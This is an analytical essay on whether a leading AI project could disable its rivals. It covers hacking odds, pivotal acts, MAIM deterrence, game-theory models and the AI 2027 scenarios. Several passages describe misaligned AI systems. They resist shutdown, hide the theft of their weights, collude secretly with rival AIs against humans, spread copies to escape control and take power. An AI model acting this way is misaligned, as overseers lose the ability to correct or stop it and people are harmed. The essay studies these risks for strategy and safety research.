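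Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be decisive, but he withdrew his claim that a project had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead. He thought a project could still keep one if research was very unevenly distributed, and guessed that a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to gain a decisive advantage. A leader also attracts talent and investment, and may be able to lobby for rules that hold others back.

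Part of Kokotajlo's disagreement with Christiano was about who the frontrunner was. Christiano agreed that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He doubted that a company could do it. Kokotajlo replied that he imagined a company taking control of the United States government, not fighting it. The company would use lobbying, activism and some underhand methods, probably after AI systems had taken control of the company itself.

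The frontrunner depends on the same public research as its rivals, so attacking them would slow its own progress too. This weakens the reason to attack that Kokotajlo's correction seems to provide, which is that stopping everyone else might preserve a lead that hoarding can't. In the example, the frontrunner gains 102 ideas a year, 90 of them from the nine other projects. If it disabled all nine for a year, it would gain only 12 ideas and they would gain none. Its lead would grow by 12 ideas, the same as without the attack, while its own progress would fall by 88%.

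An attack helps the leader more if its rivals are also hoarding ideas. Suppose the other nine projects publish half of what they find. In a year without an attack, the leader gains 57 ideas and each rival gains 50, so the lead grows by 7. If an attack stops all the rivals, the lead grows by 12. The extra 5 are the ideas each rival would have found and kept to itself. The model leaves out damage to equipment and work that a rival has to redo, which would both make an attack more useful. It still suggests that an attack slows the frontrunner least after crossover, when its own AI does most of the work, and that an early attack on the rest of the field could slow the attacker almost as much as its victims.

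### A small gap in capability

Even a lead that survives may not be decisive. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) question whether the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent people in every kind of mental work, could dominate the others. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels and suggest that the advantage may depend on the size of the gap, so that an AI at level 30 could dominate opponents at level 15 but not opponents at level 29. They find this at least as plausible as the assumption, common among people who want to race, that at some level an AI can defeat any AI from the level below.

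A large lead may be hard to gain for several reasons. Military strength may depend on having large numbers of the right weapons, such as drones, and AI may not speed up factories as much as it speeds up software. Each advance at the frontier may also be more expensive than the last, while followers can train their own models on the answers of the leader's model, a method called distillation. Followers can also steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres.

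AI that improves AI could overcome some of these obstacles. If each generation found much more efficient training methods for the next, a small head start could grow quickly, as long as the improvements did not run out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this an open question. They add that a country whose AI was improving this quickly might lose control of it and so gain no advantage. This is a strong objection to a government's plan to win the race, but a weak one against the possibility of an AI dominating the world, since that would happen through a loss of control.

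Wu's student dissertation, *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022), argues that an advantage takes time to use. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb did not explode until July 1945. A rival that sees a breakthrough coming only needs a way to block it, which usually takes less time than learning to dominate everyone. Even if the frontrunner can break into another AI's systems, it needs time to take them over completely, and the other AI may find a way to resist in the meantime.

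### Turning a score into a lead

Kokotajlo called leads of 0.3 to 3 years reasonably common, and a one-year lead normal for heavily funded technology projects, but he offered no measurements. Tests of AI models give scores rather than times, so estimating a lead in months requires converting the gap in scores. For example, if the best model's score on an index rises by 12 points a year and the next lab is 2 points behind, that lab lags by two months. If research becomes twice as fast and the gap remains 2 points, the lag falls to one month.

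AI that helps with research doesn't automatically lengthen the frontrunner's lead. If it speeds up every lab equally, the lead in months shrinks or stays the same. The frontrunner extends its lead only if its AI helps it more than other labs' AI helps them, which might happen if it kept its best model for its own researchers. Public scores could then understate its lead, because they would cover only the models it had released.

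Scores also don't distinguish a rival that is behind from one that can't continue. A lab with a slightly worse model and plenty of chips may catch up in weeks, while another with an equally good model but no spare hardware may never catch up.

Open-weight models limit how much an attack can achieve. Suppose the best of them is nine months behind the frontrunner, and an attack erases everything that every other lab has. The victims can download the open model and start again from there, so the frontrunner's lead can't exceed nine months plus the time the victims need to restore their hardware and relearn how to improve the model. Each new open release then brings them closer to the frontrunner. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observed in 2025 that many frontier models were open-weight, and took this as a sign that countries were not yet in an all-out race. If developers stopped releasing open-weight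 models, this protection would gradually fade as the public ones became outdated.

### Eight rivals at once

Suppose the frontrunner has eight rivals and a 90% chance of disabling each. If the attempts are independent, the chance of stopping all eight is

0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

If an attacker faces eight rivals and has an independent 90% chance of stopping each, there is a 38% chance that exactly one survives and a 19% chance that two or more do. With the same chance against each rival, the attacker would stop both of two rivals 81% of the time and all of 16 rivals 19% of the time. To have a 90% chance of stopping all eight, it would need about a 98.7% chance against each.

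The attempts would probably not be independent, however, because labs use some of the same software and suppliers. Suppose that one shared weakness decides the whole attack, so that it works against everybody or nobody. Each rival still has a 90% chance of being stopped, but the chance of stopping all eight is now 90% as well. If there is an even chance that the attack depends on a shared weakness and an even chance that the attempts are independent, the total is

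0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.43 ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

Shared weaknesses make an attacker more likely to hack every rival, without making any single lab easier to hack. They also make the attacker more likely to fail against all of them. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all eight fail is one in a hundred million. If all eight depend on the same weakness, it is one in ten.

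Warnings lower the attacker's odds. If the attacker hits one rival first with a 90% chance of success, and news of the attack cuts its chance against each of the other seven to 70%, it has only about a 7% chance of stopping all eight. A simultaneous attack avoids this, but it is harder to prepare and gives the attacker no chance to learn from mistakes.

All these figures assume that the attacker has a complete list of rivals. If there is a 20% chance that a secret project exists, the 43% falls to about 34%, however good the attacker is at hacking. But the attacker has to stop only those rivals who could catch up or resist in time. A project two years behind may be no obstacle to a frontrunner that needs only two months.

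### Repeated attacks

An attacker that can't stop a rival for good might keep interrupting it. Suppose it makes an attempt every *T* months, each attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and each success stops the rival for *D* months. If every stoppage ends before the next attempt, the rival loses an average of *qD* months out of every *T*, so the fraction of the time it spends working is

1 − *qD*/*T*.

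If an attacker tries every six months, and each attempt has a 50% chance of stopping a rival's work for two months, the rival can work for 1 − (0.5 × 2)/6, or five-sixths, of the time. A rival with four months of work left will then need 4 ÷ (5/6) = 4.8 months on average. In practice, it will often take either four months, because no attack succeeds in that time, or about six, because one does.

Such a campaign widens a lead slowly. If the two projects would otherwise progress at the same speed, the rival falls another month behind every six months. A frontrunner that began six months ahead would need three years to get a year ahead.

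To stop the rival completely under this formula, *qD* would have to equal *T*, which means every attempt would have to succeed and the damage would have to last until the next one. Attacking more often would slow the rival further. If the attacker in the example tried every month and each success still stopped the rival for two months, the rival could work only when the last two attempts had both failed, which would be a quarter of the time. It would still finish its four months of work, but that would take 16 months.

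The formula also assumes that the rival never learns. If each attempt instead had half the chance of the one before, starting at 50%, the expected delay from an endless series of two-month stoppages would be

2 × (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …) = 2 months.

A more capable attacker might find new ways in as quickly as the rival closed the old ones, in which case *q* would stay high. The attack would also do more harm if it erased work instead of pausing it. A rival that needs four uninterrupted months and gets hit every three will never finish, although regular backups would reduce the loss to a delay. In practice, *D* depends on how quickly victims recover and whether they have to replace equipment or only restore files.

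### What a permanent halt would take

To make a halt permanent, the frontrunner has to stop every project that could catch up, including secret ones and not just its current rivals, and keep them all stopped until it can withstand anything they might do afterwards. It also has to survive their retaliation and, unless its own AI is the one attacking, keep control of that AI.

New projects would also become harder to find over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for states to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. They expect MAIM to slow AI progress only temporarily, because better algorithms and hardware don't depend on any particular data centre. Training spread over many sites would also improve, and eventually a project could surpass today's most advanced AI without a big data centre.

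If the computing power needed for a given model halves every year, a model that needs eight large data centres now will need one in three years and an eighth of one in six. An attacker that can watch the few places capable of training a dangerous model today would have to watch many more later. It could avoid this by controlling the supply of chips, or by becoming so powerful that a model at today's frontier no longer threatened it. Either would take much more than hacking into laboratories.

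The frontrunner might also lose the race after an attack, because its rivals could respond by pooling their chips and researchers into one serious competitor. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be hard to form, since AI research depends on a few talented people working closely together and large groups leak information. But an attack would give the victims a common enemy and a much better reason to trust one another. Kokotajlo also pointed out that a successful coalition is just another project, which could itself gain a decisive advantage.

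### A singleton that forms later

Even if an attacker fails to disable every rival, the world may not stay multipolar. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a singleton with a world of many AI systems in a fairly stable balance, but such a balance can last for years and then end. In chapter 11 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how a singleton might emerge later if several powers remain after advanced AI arrives.

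A further breakthrough might make one power dominant, even if the powers had been evenly matched for years. For example, a society that had reached human-level machine intelligence by copying human brains might later invent a much stronger kind of AI. Christiano's argument about worse versions would apply to that leap too, and evenly matched powers might watch one another more closely.

One power might also gain an advantage over everyone else by growing larger, without a breakthrough or an attack. Human organisations become less efficient as they expand, partly because it gets harder to catch members who pursue their own interests. Bostrom describes digital *superorganisms*, groups of minds, perhaps copies of one another, that share a single goal and will sacrifice themselves for it. Such a group would need much less supervision, so it could keep growing past the size at which a company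 or an army becomes unmanageable.

The remaining route is agreement. In his earlier essay on singletons, Bostrom listed problems that competing powers might want to solve together. They include arms races and a rush to colonise space, which the economist Robin Hanson's model predicts would use up much of the available resources. They also include a single state or small group gaining a decisive technological advantage and using it to harm everyone else. An attack on rival AI projects would create a similar danger. Powers that had survived or feared such an attack might accept a common authority to prevent another. They would have to trust it with enough force to restrain them all, and they might disagree about how to divide control.

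These routes mean that the immediate outcome of an attack and the eventual number of powers can differ.

| Outcome of the attack | Immediate effect | What could still produce a singleton |
|---|---|---|
| All rivals stopped | The frontrunner works alone until the fastest victim recovers | It becomes unassailable before then and no government stops it |
| Some rivals missed | The survivors continue, now on guard | They are too far behind to resist, or a later attack stops them |
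| Open copies survive | Anyone with enough hardware can restart from the best public model | The frontrunner controls the hardware or outgrows the threat |
| Rivals merge or bargain | The frontrunner faces a stronger competitor or negotiates | The coalition wins, or the powers create a common authority |

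## Sabotage ordered by developers or states

People who order an attack on rival AI projects must deal with how others respond. Some writers still think a careful developer should use its AI to stop all other projects. Others expect governments to sabotage whichever country is about to win, which would tend to keep several powers in the race.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky thinks it is much harder to build a safe superintelligence than a dangerous one. If so, a careful developer can't protect the world just by finishing first, because a careless competitor may finish a few months later. The developer also has to use its AI to make sure that nobody else builds a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example, which he didn't offer as a real plan, was an AI that burned all the world's GPUs, the chips used to train AI models.

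Some pivotal acts would give a project more time without interfering with its rivals. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia that explains many of Yudkowsky's ideas, gives the example of fifty researchers who are in a race with the rest of the world and moving at the same speed. They use an AI to copy their minds into computers and run them much faster, which gives them almost unlimited time to check their work. Sabotage would also gain time, but by slowing everyone else down.

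Yudkowsky doubted that there could be a "pivotal weak act", one that an AI too weak to be dangerous could carry out and that would stop any other project from destroying the world a year later. He wrote that nobody had managed to name one, in a passage that the AI researcher Andrew Critch quotes in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. An AI could be very good at breaking into computers without being good at everything, so hacking looks like a candidate. But an attack that delayed each rival by four months would fail Yudkowsky's test unless the developer could keep repeating it. An AI able to break into every leading lab and keep them all shut for a year might not be weak enough to trust.

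Critch objects to the plan even if it is feasible. He thinks a team that intends to shut down other projects by force will start to distrust its own members, because some might not go along. If the team built a powerful AI, it would be under pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves or shut the team down, and might act rashly. Other labs and armed forces that learned of the plan would also have reason to see the team as a threat. He prefers a *pivotal process*, in which many people and institutions bring about the same result together. He admits that this would require solving many coordination problems, and he doesn't claim that humanity will manage it.

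Defenders of pivotal acts agree that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better. They argue that since none exists, the job falls to whoever can do it. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint that a small group shouldn't have so much control, but not to Critch's objection, because the harm he describes begins before anybody has an AI that could carry out the plan. A developer could try to keep its intentions secret, but many employees would have to know, and rivals who found out would be even more alarmed.

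### Keeping the strongest AI to oneself

A developer can deny others the strongest AI without attacking them, by not releasing it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the research group Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned that a small group might use AI to seize control of a country. One danger they identified is exclusive access. If a project's leaders had sole use of an AI much better than any other at strategy, weapons design and hacking, other people would have little to resist them with.

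A project with a short lead might want to withhold its AI so that others can't use it, and sabotage rivals so that they can't build their own. Its leaders could also stage a coup before sabotaging anyone, which would give them a state's laws, cyber forces and army to use against their competitors.

Leaving rivals in business wouldn't fully prevent a power grab. Barnett and Scher (2025) accept that having many developers may make one less likely, but they point out that a would-be dictator would still have other tools, such as extortion. Their research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours a global halt to frontier AI.

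### Why trailing states might strike first

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Hendrycks, the former Google head Schmidt and Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They expect that if a state tries to dominate the world through AI, its rivals will sabotage the attempt. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM, states threaten to sabotage a project before it is finished.

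The sabotage would escalate in steps. States would begin with espionage to find out how far a rival has got. They could then damage its work covertly, for example by corrupting a model during training, much as the Stuxnet worm secretly damaged Iran's nuclear equipment. If that failed, they could attack data centres openly, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, physically. At each step, the attacker would show how seriously it takes the rival's project and give the rival a chance to stop.

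In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that sabotage would be easy. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They call security at most labs remarkably lax, and think powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. A developer could protect itself, but this would take time and money away from its research.

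Hendrycks and colleagues reverse Bostrom's argument by expecting rivals to disable the leader before its advantage becomes decisive. They call MAIM a multipolar strategy because it is meant to stop any one state from gaining sole control of superintelligence.

A trailing state has an easier task than a frontrunner in one respect, because it may only have to stop the leader and not every serious rival. Several trailing states might also try. If three of them each had an independent 50% chance of crippling the leading project, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. The damage would not have to be permanent, since a six-month stoppage is enough to erase a six-month lead.

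This advantage shrinks if the leading country has several strong labs. Suppose that four American companies are at the front and China has a 60% chance of stopping each. The chance of stopping all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%, so China would probably slow some of them but leave at least one ahead. Merging the American projects would remove this protection. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper arguing that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, similarly warns that securing a project well probably means concentrating it, which exposes it to a single military attack.

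Barnett and Scher argue that the threat of sabotage works only if security is strong enough to keep terrorists and other small groups from stealing models, but weak enough for states to watch and sabotage each other's projects. That range may be narrow, and better AI hackers could eliminate it by giving small groups abilities that only states have now. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if security became too strong for cyberattacks to work, deterrence would rest solely on threats of missile attack, which they consider dangerously unstable.

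### Seeing the danger in time

A state can only sabotage a project it knows about. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) explains why AI projects are hard to monitor. Spies can count chips and data centres, but better algorithms are harder to detect. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, after spending far less than American developers did on theirs, senior American officials said it had surprised them. Monitoring is also difficult because work is spread over many labs and sites.

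Overestimating or underestimating a rival's progress could be disastrous. The United States might see China buying chips for an ordinary cloud service, wrongly conclude that China was close to superintelligence, and attack. It might also miss a real breakthrough. A government that fears missing one has a reason to strike on weak evidence, and its rival, knowing this, has a reason to strike even earlier. Spying to find out how far a rival has got is also a problem, because the information may help the spy catch up.

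Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the risk of conflict, but they say this is true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They want states to reduce the risk by agreeing on data centre inspections and ways to verify where chips are. This is a fair defence of the policy, but it is less help in predicting whether sabotage would stop a frontrunner, since states could not sabotage a project they had not detected.

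Critics also complain that nobody has said exactly what would trigger an attack. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), observes that a leader could expand its computing power and training runs gradually, so that no single step seemed worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose a red line at *intelligence recursion*, meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. They add that vague threats can still deter. American generals have said they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested that threshold.

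Recursion may be too late a signal. David Abecassis of MIRI argued that it could lead to superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that states could choose an earlier red line if necessary. Barnett and Scher describe the problem in terms of *breakout time*, the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If its rivals need two months to notice, one to decide and one to carry out the sabotage, they can act in time when breakout takes six months, but not when it takes three. Once AI systems can do AI research, breakout may be quick even with few chips. States might then have to delete those systems, and would struggle to prove to each other that they had.

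MAIM is therefore weakest in a fast takeoff, when a frontrunner has its best chance of becoming a singleton. In a slow takeoff, states have more time to act but less reason to, because the leader may never get far enough ahead to threaten them.

### Delay, retaliation and escalation

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A state that gives up its project loses roughly what it would lose if a rival sabotaged it, so it may as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't change the leading state's mind. That state has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and if it refuses to negotiate, other states learn that they face a determined opponent.

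Rivals may also become harder to delay. Barnett and Scher ask whether the two sides would run out of usable methods as each used them up and the other repaired its defences. Delaney suggests that an attacker could do longer-lasting damage by planting hidden faults in a model, or merely claiming to have done so, because the owner might then be afraid to use that model for military work. A false claim would take the attacker almost no effort, although the owner could learn to ignore it.

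A state that sabotages a nuclear power also risks retaliation. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could eliminate a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over an activity that looks harmless, especially while many politicians regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if one side's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. A government might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. Secret cyberattacks are also dangerous because a country may enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has already compromised its systems.

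Peter Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence reliable. The victim of a nuclear attack would know who launched it and could be expected to hit back, but neither is certain with sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM doesn't need retaliation, because the sabotage itself sets the project back, and that a project can be at risk even if its owner never learns who attacked it. But anonymity also makes sabotage less useful as a warning, because the victim can't negotiate with an unknown attacker.

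Hendrycks and Khoja regard the bid for dominance as the aggressive act and the sabotage as self-defence. Other researchers want to reduce the need for such attacks. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to prepare to withstand other countries' advanced AI rather than try to win the race or slow it down. A country prepared in this way has less reason to attack a rival's projects because it has less to fear from the rival's lead.

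### An estimate

Delaney puts the chance that MAIM will work at about 25%. He takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, and multiplies three judgements of his own:

- 70% that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless
- 60% that, if so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months
- 60% that, if both happen, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war

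The product is 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months, but his second judgement already includes that delay. By his figures, the chance of such a delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%, and 25% is the chance of the delay followed by an American retreat.

The 42% covers every kind of attack, from hacking to nuclear strikes. Delaney thinks the milder ones are much more likely, but he doesn't estimate how often hacking alone would cause a six-month delay. He also suggests that if China can keep stealing American models, it may never fall far enough behind to need an attack, although it may lack the chips to make full use of the stolen models.

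### What game theory adds

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the race between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both would do better if they both cooperated. Mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse in Root's model, although repetition often helps players in a Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate because each can punish the other later. Powerful new weapons and the possibility of a first strike also make the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible when the model includes the growing risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides.

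Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is less hopeful about shared disaster. He models two competitors racing to deploy an advanced AI, either of which could cause a catastrophe that hurts both. In a simplified version with made-up numbers, the first to deploy has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100 and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe in which each side loses 1,000. The other side gets nothing if the AI is safe.

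- Deploying first is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −120.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth 0.8 × 0 − 0.2 × 1,000 = −200.

Deploying first is better by 80, although both options are terrible. If the catastrophe means a loss of 10,000, the values become −1,920 and −2,000, still 80 apart. The size of the catastrophe cancels out, so making it larger does not slow the race. Tan calls the conditions in which competitors deploy despite expecting a loss the "suicide region".

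The result depends on the assumption that the rival will deploy no matter what the other side does. Tan defends this assumption by saying that his model begins when the race is already under way. He contrasts his model with a 2025 one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players first decide whether to race, and a large enough risk of catastrophe can make cooperation stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise describes conditions under which two self-interested states would both choose to pause.

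Tan's model doesn't include sabotage, and adding it changes the result. Suppose one side can try to sabotage its rival, with a 50% chance of leaving nobody with the AI. If the attempt fails, the rival deploys first. Either way, effort and retaliation reduce the attacker's payoff by 30. If the catastrophe is a loss of 1,000, the expected payoff of sabotage is 0.5 × (−200) − 30 = −130, slightly worse than deploying first. If the loss is 10,000, the expected payoff is 0.5 × (−2,000) − 30 = −1,030, far better than the −1,920 from deploying first. Unlike in Tan's model, the size of the catastrophe affects the choice, because sabotage can prevent it.

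A state that takes the danger of AI more seriously may therefore be more willing to sabotage a rival. But if the loss from retaliation were 1,000 instead of 30, deploying first would be better in both cases. The choice between racing and sabotage depends heavily on how the victim is likely to respond, which neither side can be sure of in advance.

### Whether anyone could deter a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI has no country to lose to retaliation. People could threaten to switch off its hardware, but they would want to do that anyway, and a threat deters its target only if the target expects to be spared for behaving. Rendall and colleagues describe the result as a security dilemma. People fear that the AI will gain the upper hand, the AI expects them to shut it down, and both may have an incentive to strike first even if they would prefer to cooperate.

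King's College London's *Shall we play a game* describes simulated nuclear crises in which current AI models played against each other. In one game with a deadline, Google's Gemini predicted that OpenAI's GPT would avoid nuclear weapons for fear of Gemini's nuclear superiority, but GPT then launched a devastating nuclear attack. This gives some reason for caution, because it suggests that the threat of nuclear retaliation may not restrain a model as its opponent expects. The games are weak evidence of what an AI would risk to protect itself, since the models had no hardware of their own at stake.

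Physically stopping an AI, for example by destroying the only data centre that holds it, would work whatever the AI's goals or fears were. Rendall and colleagues think this is possible only before the AI becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it could spread copies of itself over the internet or persuade people to keep it running. They cite a suggestion by Lukas Gloor that the AI might send its code to foreign governments with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. States that had been ready to sabotage the AI might then protect it.

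MAIM could still reduce the danger by slowing the development of such systems. Barnett and Scher warn that it wouldn't remove the danger, since states that no longer feared domination by one another might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons. An attack by a misaligned AI could also set off the retaliation that MAIM is supposed to control. If an AI running in American data centres disabled Chinese labs, China might well conclude that the United States had ordered the attack.

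## What written scenarios assume about attacks on rivals

Anyone who writes a detailed story about an AI race has to decide who attacks whom, whether the attack works, and what the victim does next. Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) did this month by month in *AI 2027*, which they presented as their best guess about how superintelligence might arrive. In it, governments steal from and sabotage each other's AI projects, but nobody eliminates a serious rival by hacking. In both endings, a single dominant power still forms, through a deal between the two strongest AI systems.

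### Theft, sabotage and forced mergers

The frontrunner in *AI 2027* is a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Other American companies are three to nine months behind, and its main Chinese competitor, DeepCent, is about six months behind. In early 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-2, which is almost as good as the best human hackers and can run as thousands of copies at once. Chinese spies and hackers steal its weights, and by August DeepCent is two months behind.

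The American president retaliates by ordering cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do no serious immediate damage because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to one heavily guarded site and disconnected it from outside networks. The threat of further attacks still hampers China, which leaves chips at less secure sites out of the main project. By October, OpenBrain has Agent-4, whose hacking is superhuman, but company executives still expect that sabotaging the Chinese project would probably take physical strikes.

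The other American companies are much easier to deal with. In one ending, the president uses the Defense Production Act, a law that gives the government powers over private industry, to shut down the AI projects of five of them and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. This weakens rivals more than anything else in the story, and it involves no hacking. But it requires a government that backs the frontrunner, and the companies agree partly because they get a place in the combined project.

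In AI 2027, Agent-4 is misaligned, but it doesn't attack other labs or try to escape. OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility, and Agent-4 plans to make the company's next model, Agent-5, loyal to itself. An attack on a competitor would put that plan at risk.

### Endings in which the AI systems bargain

*AI 2027* splits into two endings after evidence of Agent-4's misalignment leaks to the press. In the race ending, OpenBrain carries on and builds Agent-5. The company's leaders give Agent-5 more freedom partly because it could carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China, but no such attack decides the race. Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart, DeepCent-2, secretly agree to support each other against the humans, and each persuades its country to arm itself. In 2029, the two governments make peace and replace both systems with a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, which secretly serves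 its predecessors' goals. It has no rival, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone.

In the slowdown ending, people shut Agent-4 down and lose their lead while they train a safer model. By December 2027, the two projects have similar AI systems and very strong security, so neither can gain much by hacking the other. But OpenBrain has five times as much computing power and gradually pulls ahead. By February 2028, its hacking agents are slowing Chinese progress by 40%. DeepCent still builds a superhuman AI, which offers to betray China in return for a share of space's resources. The American AI accepts, and the two design a version of Consensus-1 to enforce their bargain. In 2030, the AI systems help overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a world government under American control.

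The bargain between the two AI systems is easier to complete than an attack on every rival would be, because they don't have to find every hidden chip. Once most chips in both countries can run only Consensus-1, a government that wanted to attack the other country would first have to win a civil war.

AI 2027 also explains why Agent-5 avoids risks. If it reached space a few years later, it would lose only a tiny fraction of what it could eventually gain, whereas a failed coup might let people stop it permanently. Bostrom thought that an AI with unlimited wants might accept a gamble that a state would refuse. But even such an AI would prefer a slow, reliable route to a fast, risky one if it lost little by waiting. It would have less reason to wait if a competitor might overtake it.

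People on both sides lose in the race ending. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect the same of any race to superintelligence. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the book's website, they argue that it doesn't matter who wins, because developers can't yet make an AI do what they intend. If they are right, sabotaging every careless competitor would make a developer safer only if somebody used the time gained to solve that problem.

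### The numbers behind the sabotage

Romeo Dean, who co-wrote the story, estimated the effects of its cyberattacks in a supplement, *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025). He measures an AI's skill by its *hacking horizon*. An AI with a horizon of ten hours can complete half of the hacking tasks that would take a team of five top professionals ten hours. His estimates are based on the story's "race" ending.

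| Date in the story | OpenBrain's hacking horizon | DeepCent's hacking horizon | Slowdown of DeepCent | Slowdown of OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2027 | 24 hours | 10 hours | 3% | 2% |
| August 2027 | 400 hours | 100 hours | 10% | 3% |
| December 2027 | 200,000 hours | 4,000 hours | 40% | 5% |

Even a fifty-fold advantage in hacking horizon therefore only slows DeepCent. Dean relied partly on a poll of ten people at a security forecasting session. They estimated that in a cyberwar where China's AI had a horizon of one day, the American AI would need a horizon of about 23 days to add at least a month to the American lead within three months. Losing one month in three is a slowdown of about a third, so Dean's 40% is in line with the poll. But ten people's guesses about an unprecedented situation are weak evidence.

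Dean also estimates how much AI speeds up each project's research. In December 2027, OpenBrain improves its algorithms 1,000 times as fast as it would without AI, and DeepCent 200 times as fast. He explains in a footnote that a 10% slowdown turns a multiplier of 27.78 into one of 25. (He attributes this slowdown to China there, which contradicts his main text.) By the same method, DeepCent's multiplier without sabotage would be 200 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 333, and OpenBrain's would be 1,000 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1,053. OpenBrain would then be about three times as fast as DeepCent instead of five times, so sabotage widens its lead in the race ending but doesn't create it.

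The same 40% matters more in the slowdown ending. In February 2028, the American multiplier is 200 and the Chinese one is 150. If the 150 includes the damage from sabotage, China would have reached 250 without it and been ahead. If it doesn't, the attacks cut China's effective multiplier to 90. Either way, a moderate, temporary slowdown has a large effect because the two projects are close and both are moving fast.

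One of the story's authors later acknowledged that the team had explored sabotage between the projects less than theft, and had assumed, without much confidence, that the two sides' efforts would roughly cancel out. That assumption fits Dean's estimates for April, when the slowdowns are 3% and 2%, but not those for December. The author also thought the story could change considerably if attackers had more of an advantage, because both sides might slow down a great deal, as the proponents of MAIM expect. More effective hacking would therefore not necessarily help the frontrunner. Dean tentatively expects both projects to approach a limit that favours defenders instead, during 2028, after each has reached the highest security level for its weights.

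### A race with closer rivals

The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes two assumptions from the group's earlier story, *AI 2027*. OpenBrain now has two American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, only a month behind, and Agent-4 resists being shut down. Kokotajlo admits that Agent-4's passive acceptance of shutdown was a flaw in the original slowdown ending.

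Agent-4 still doesn't attack its competitors. It handles much of OpenBrain's security, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and hides the theft. At DeepCent, it secretly allies with the company's own misaligned AI, Deep-1, whose improved version is Deep-2. Two American companies, NeuroMorph and Elaris, also merge. After the government orders Agent-4's shutdown, the president transfers most of OpenBrain's computing power to Elaris, and OpenBrain, the original frontrunner, loses the race to a competitor whose AI looks more trustworthy.

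Agent-4 then publishes its own weights, and more than a dozen countries start using it. Some of them launch cyberattacks to slow American AI. The United States retaliates, but Agent-4 is better at hacking than the Elaris model, Elara-3, and helps its hosts recover quickly. The United States can't destroy Agent-4 either, because copies are all over the world. An Iranian drone attack on an Elaris data centre and threats of nuclear war lead all sides to negotiate. The three AI systems agree to divide space among themselves and design another Consensus-1 to enforce the division.

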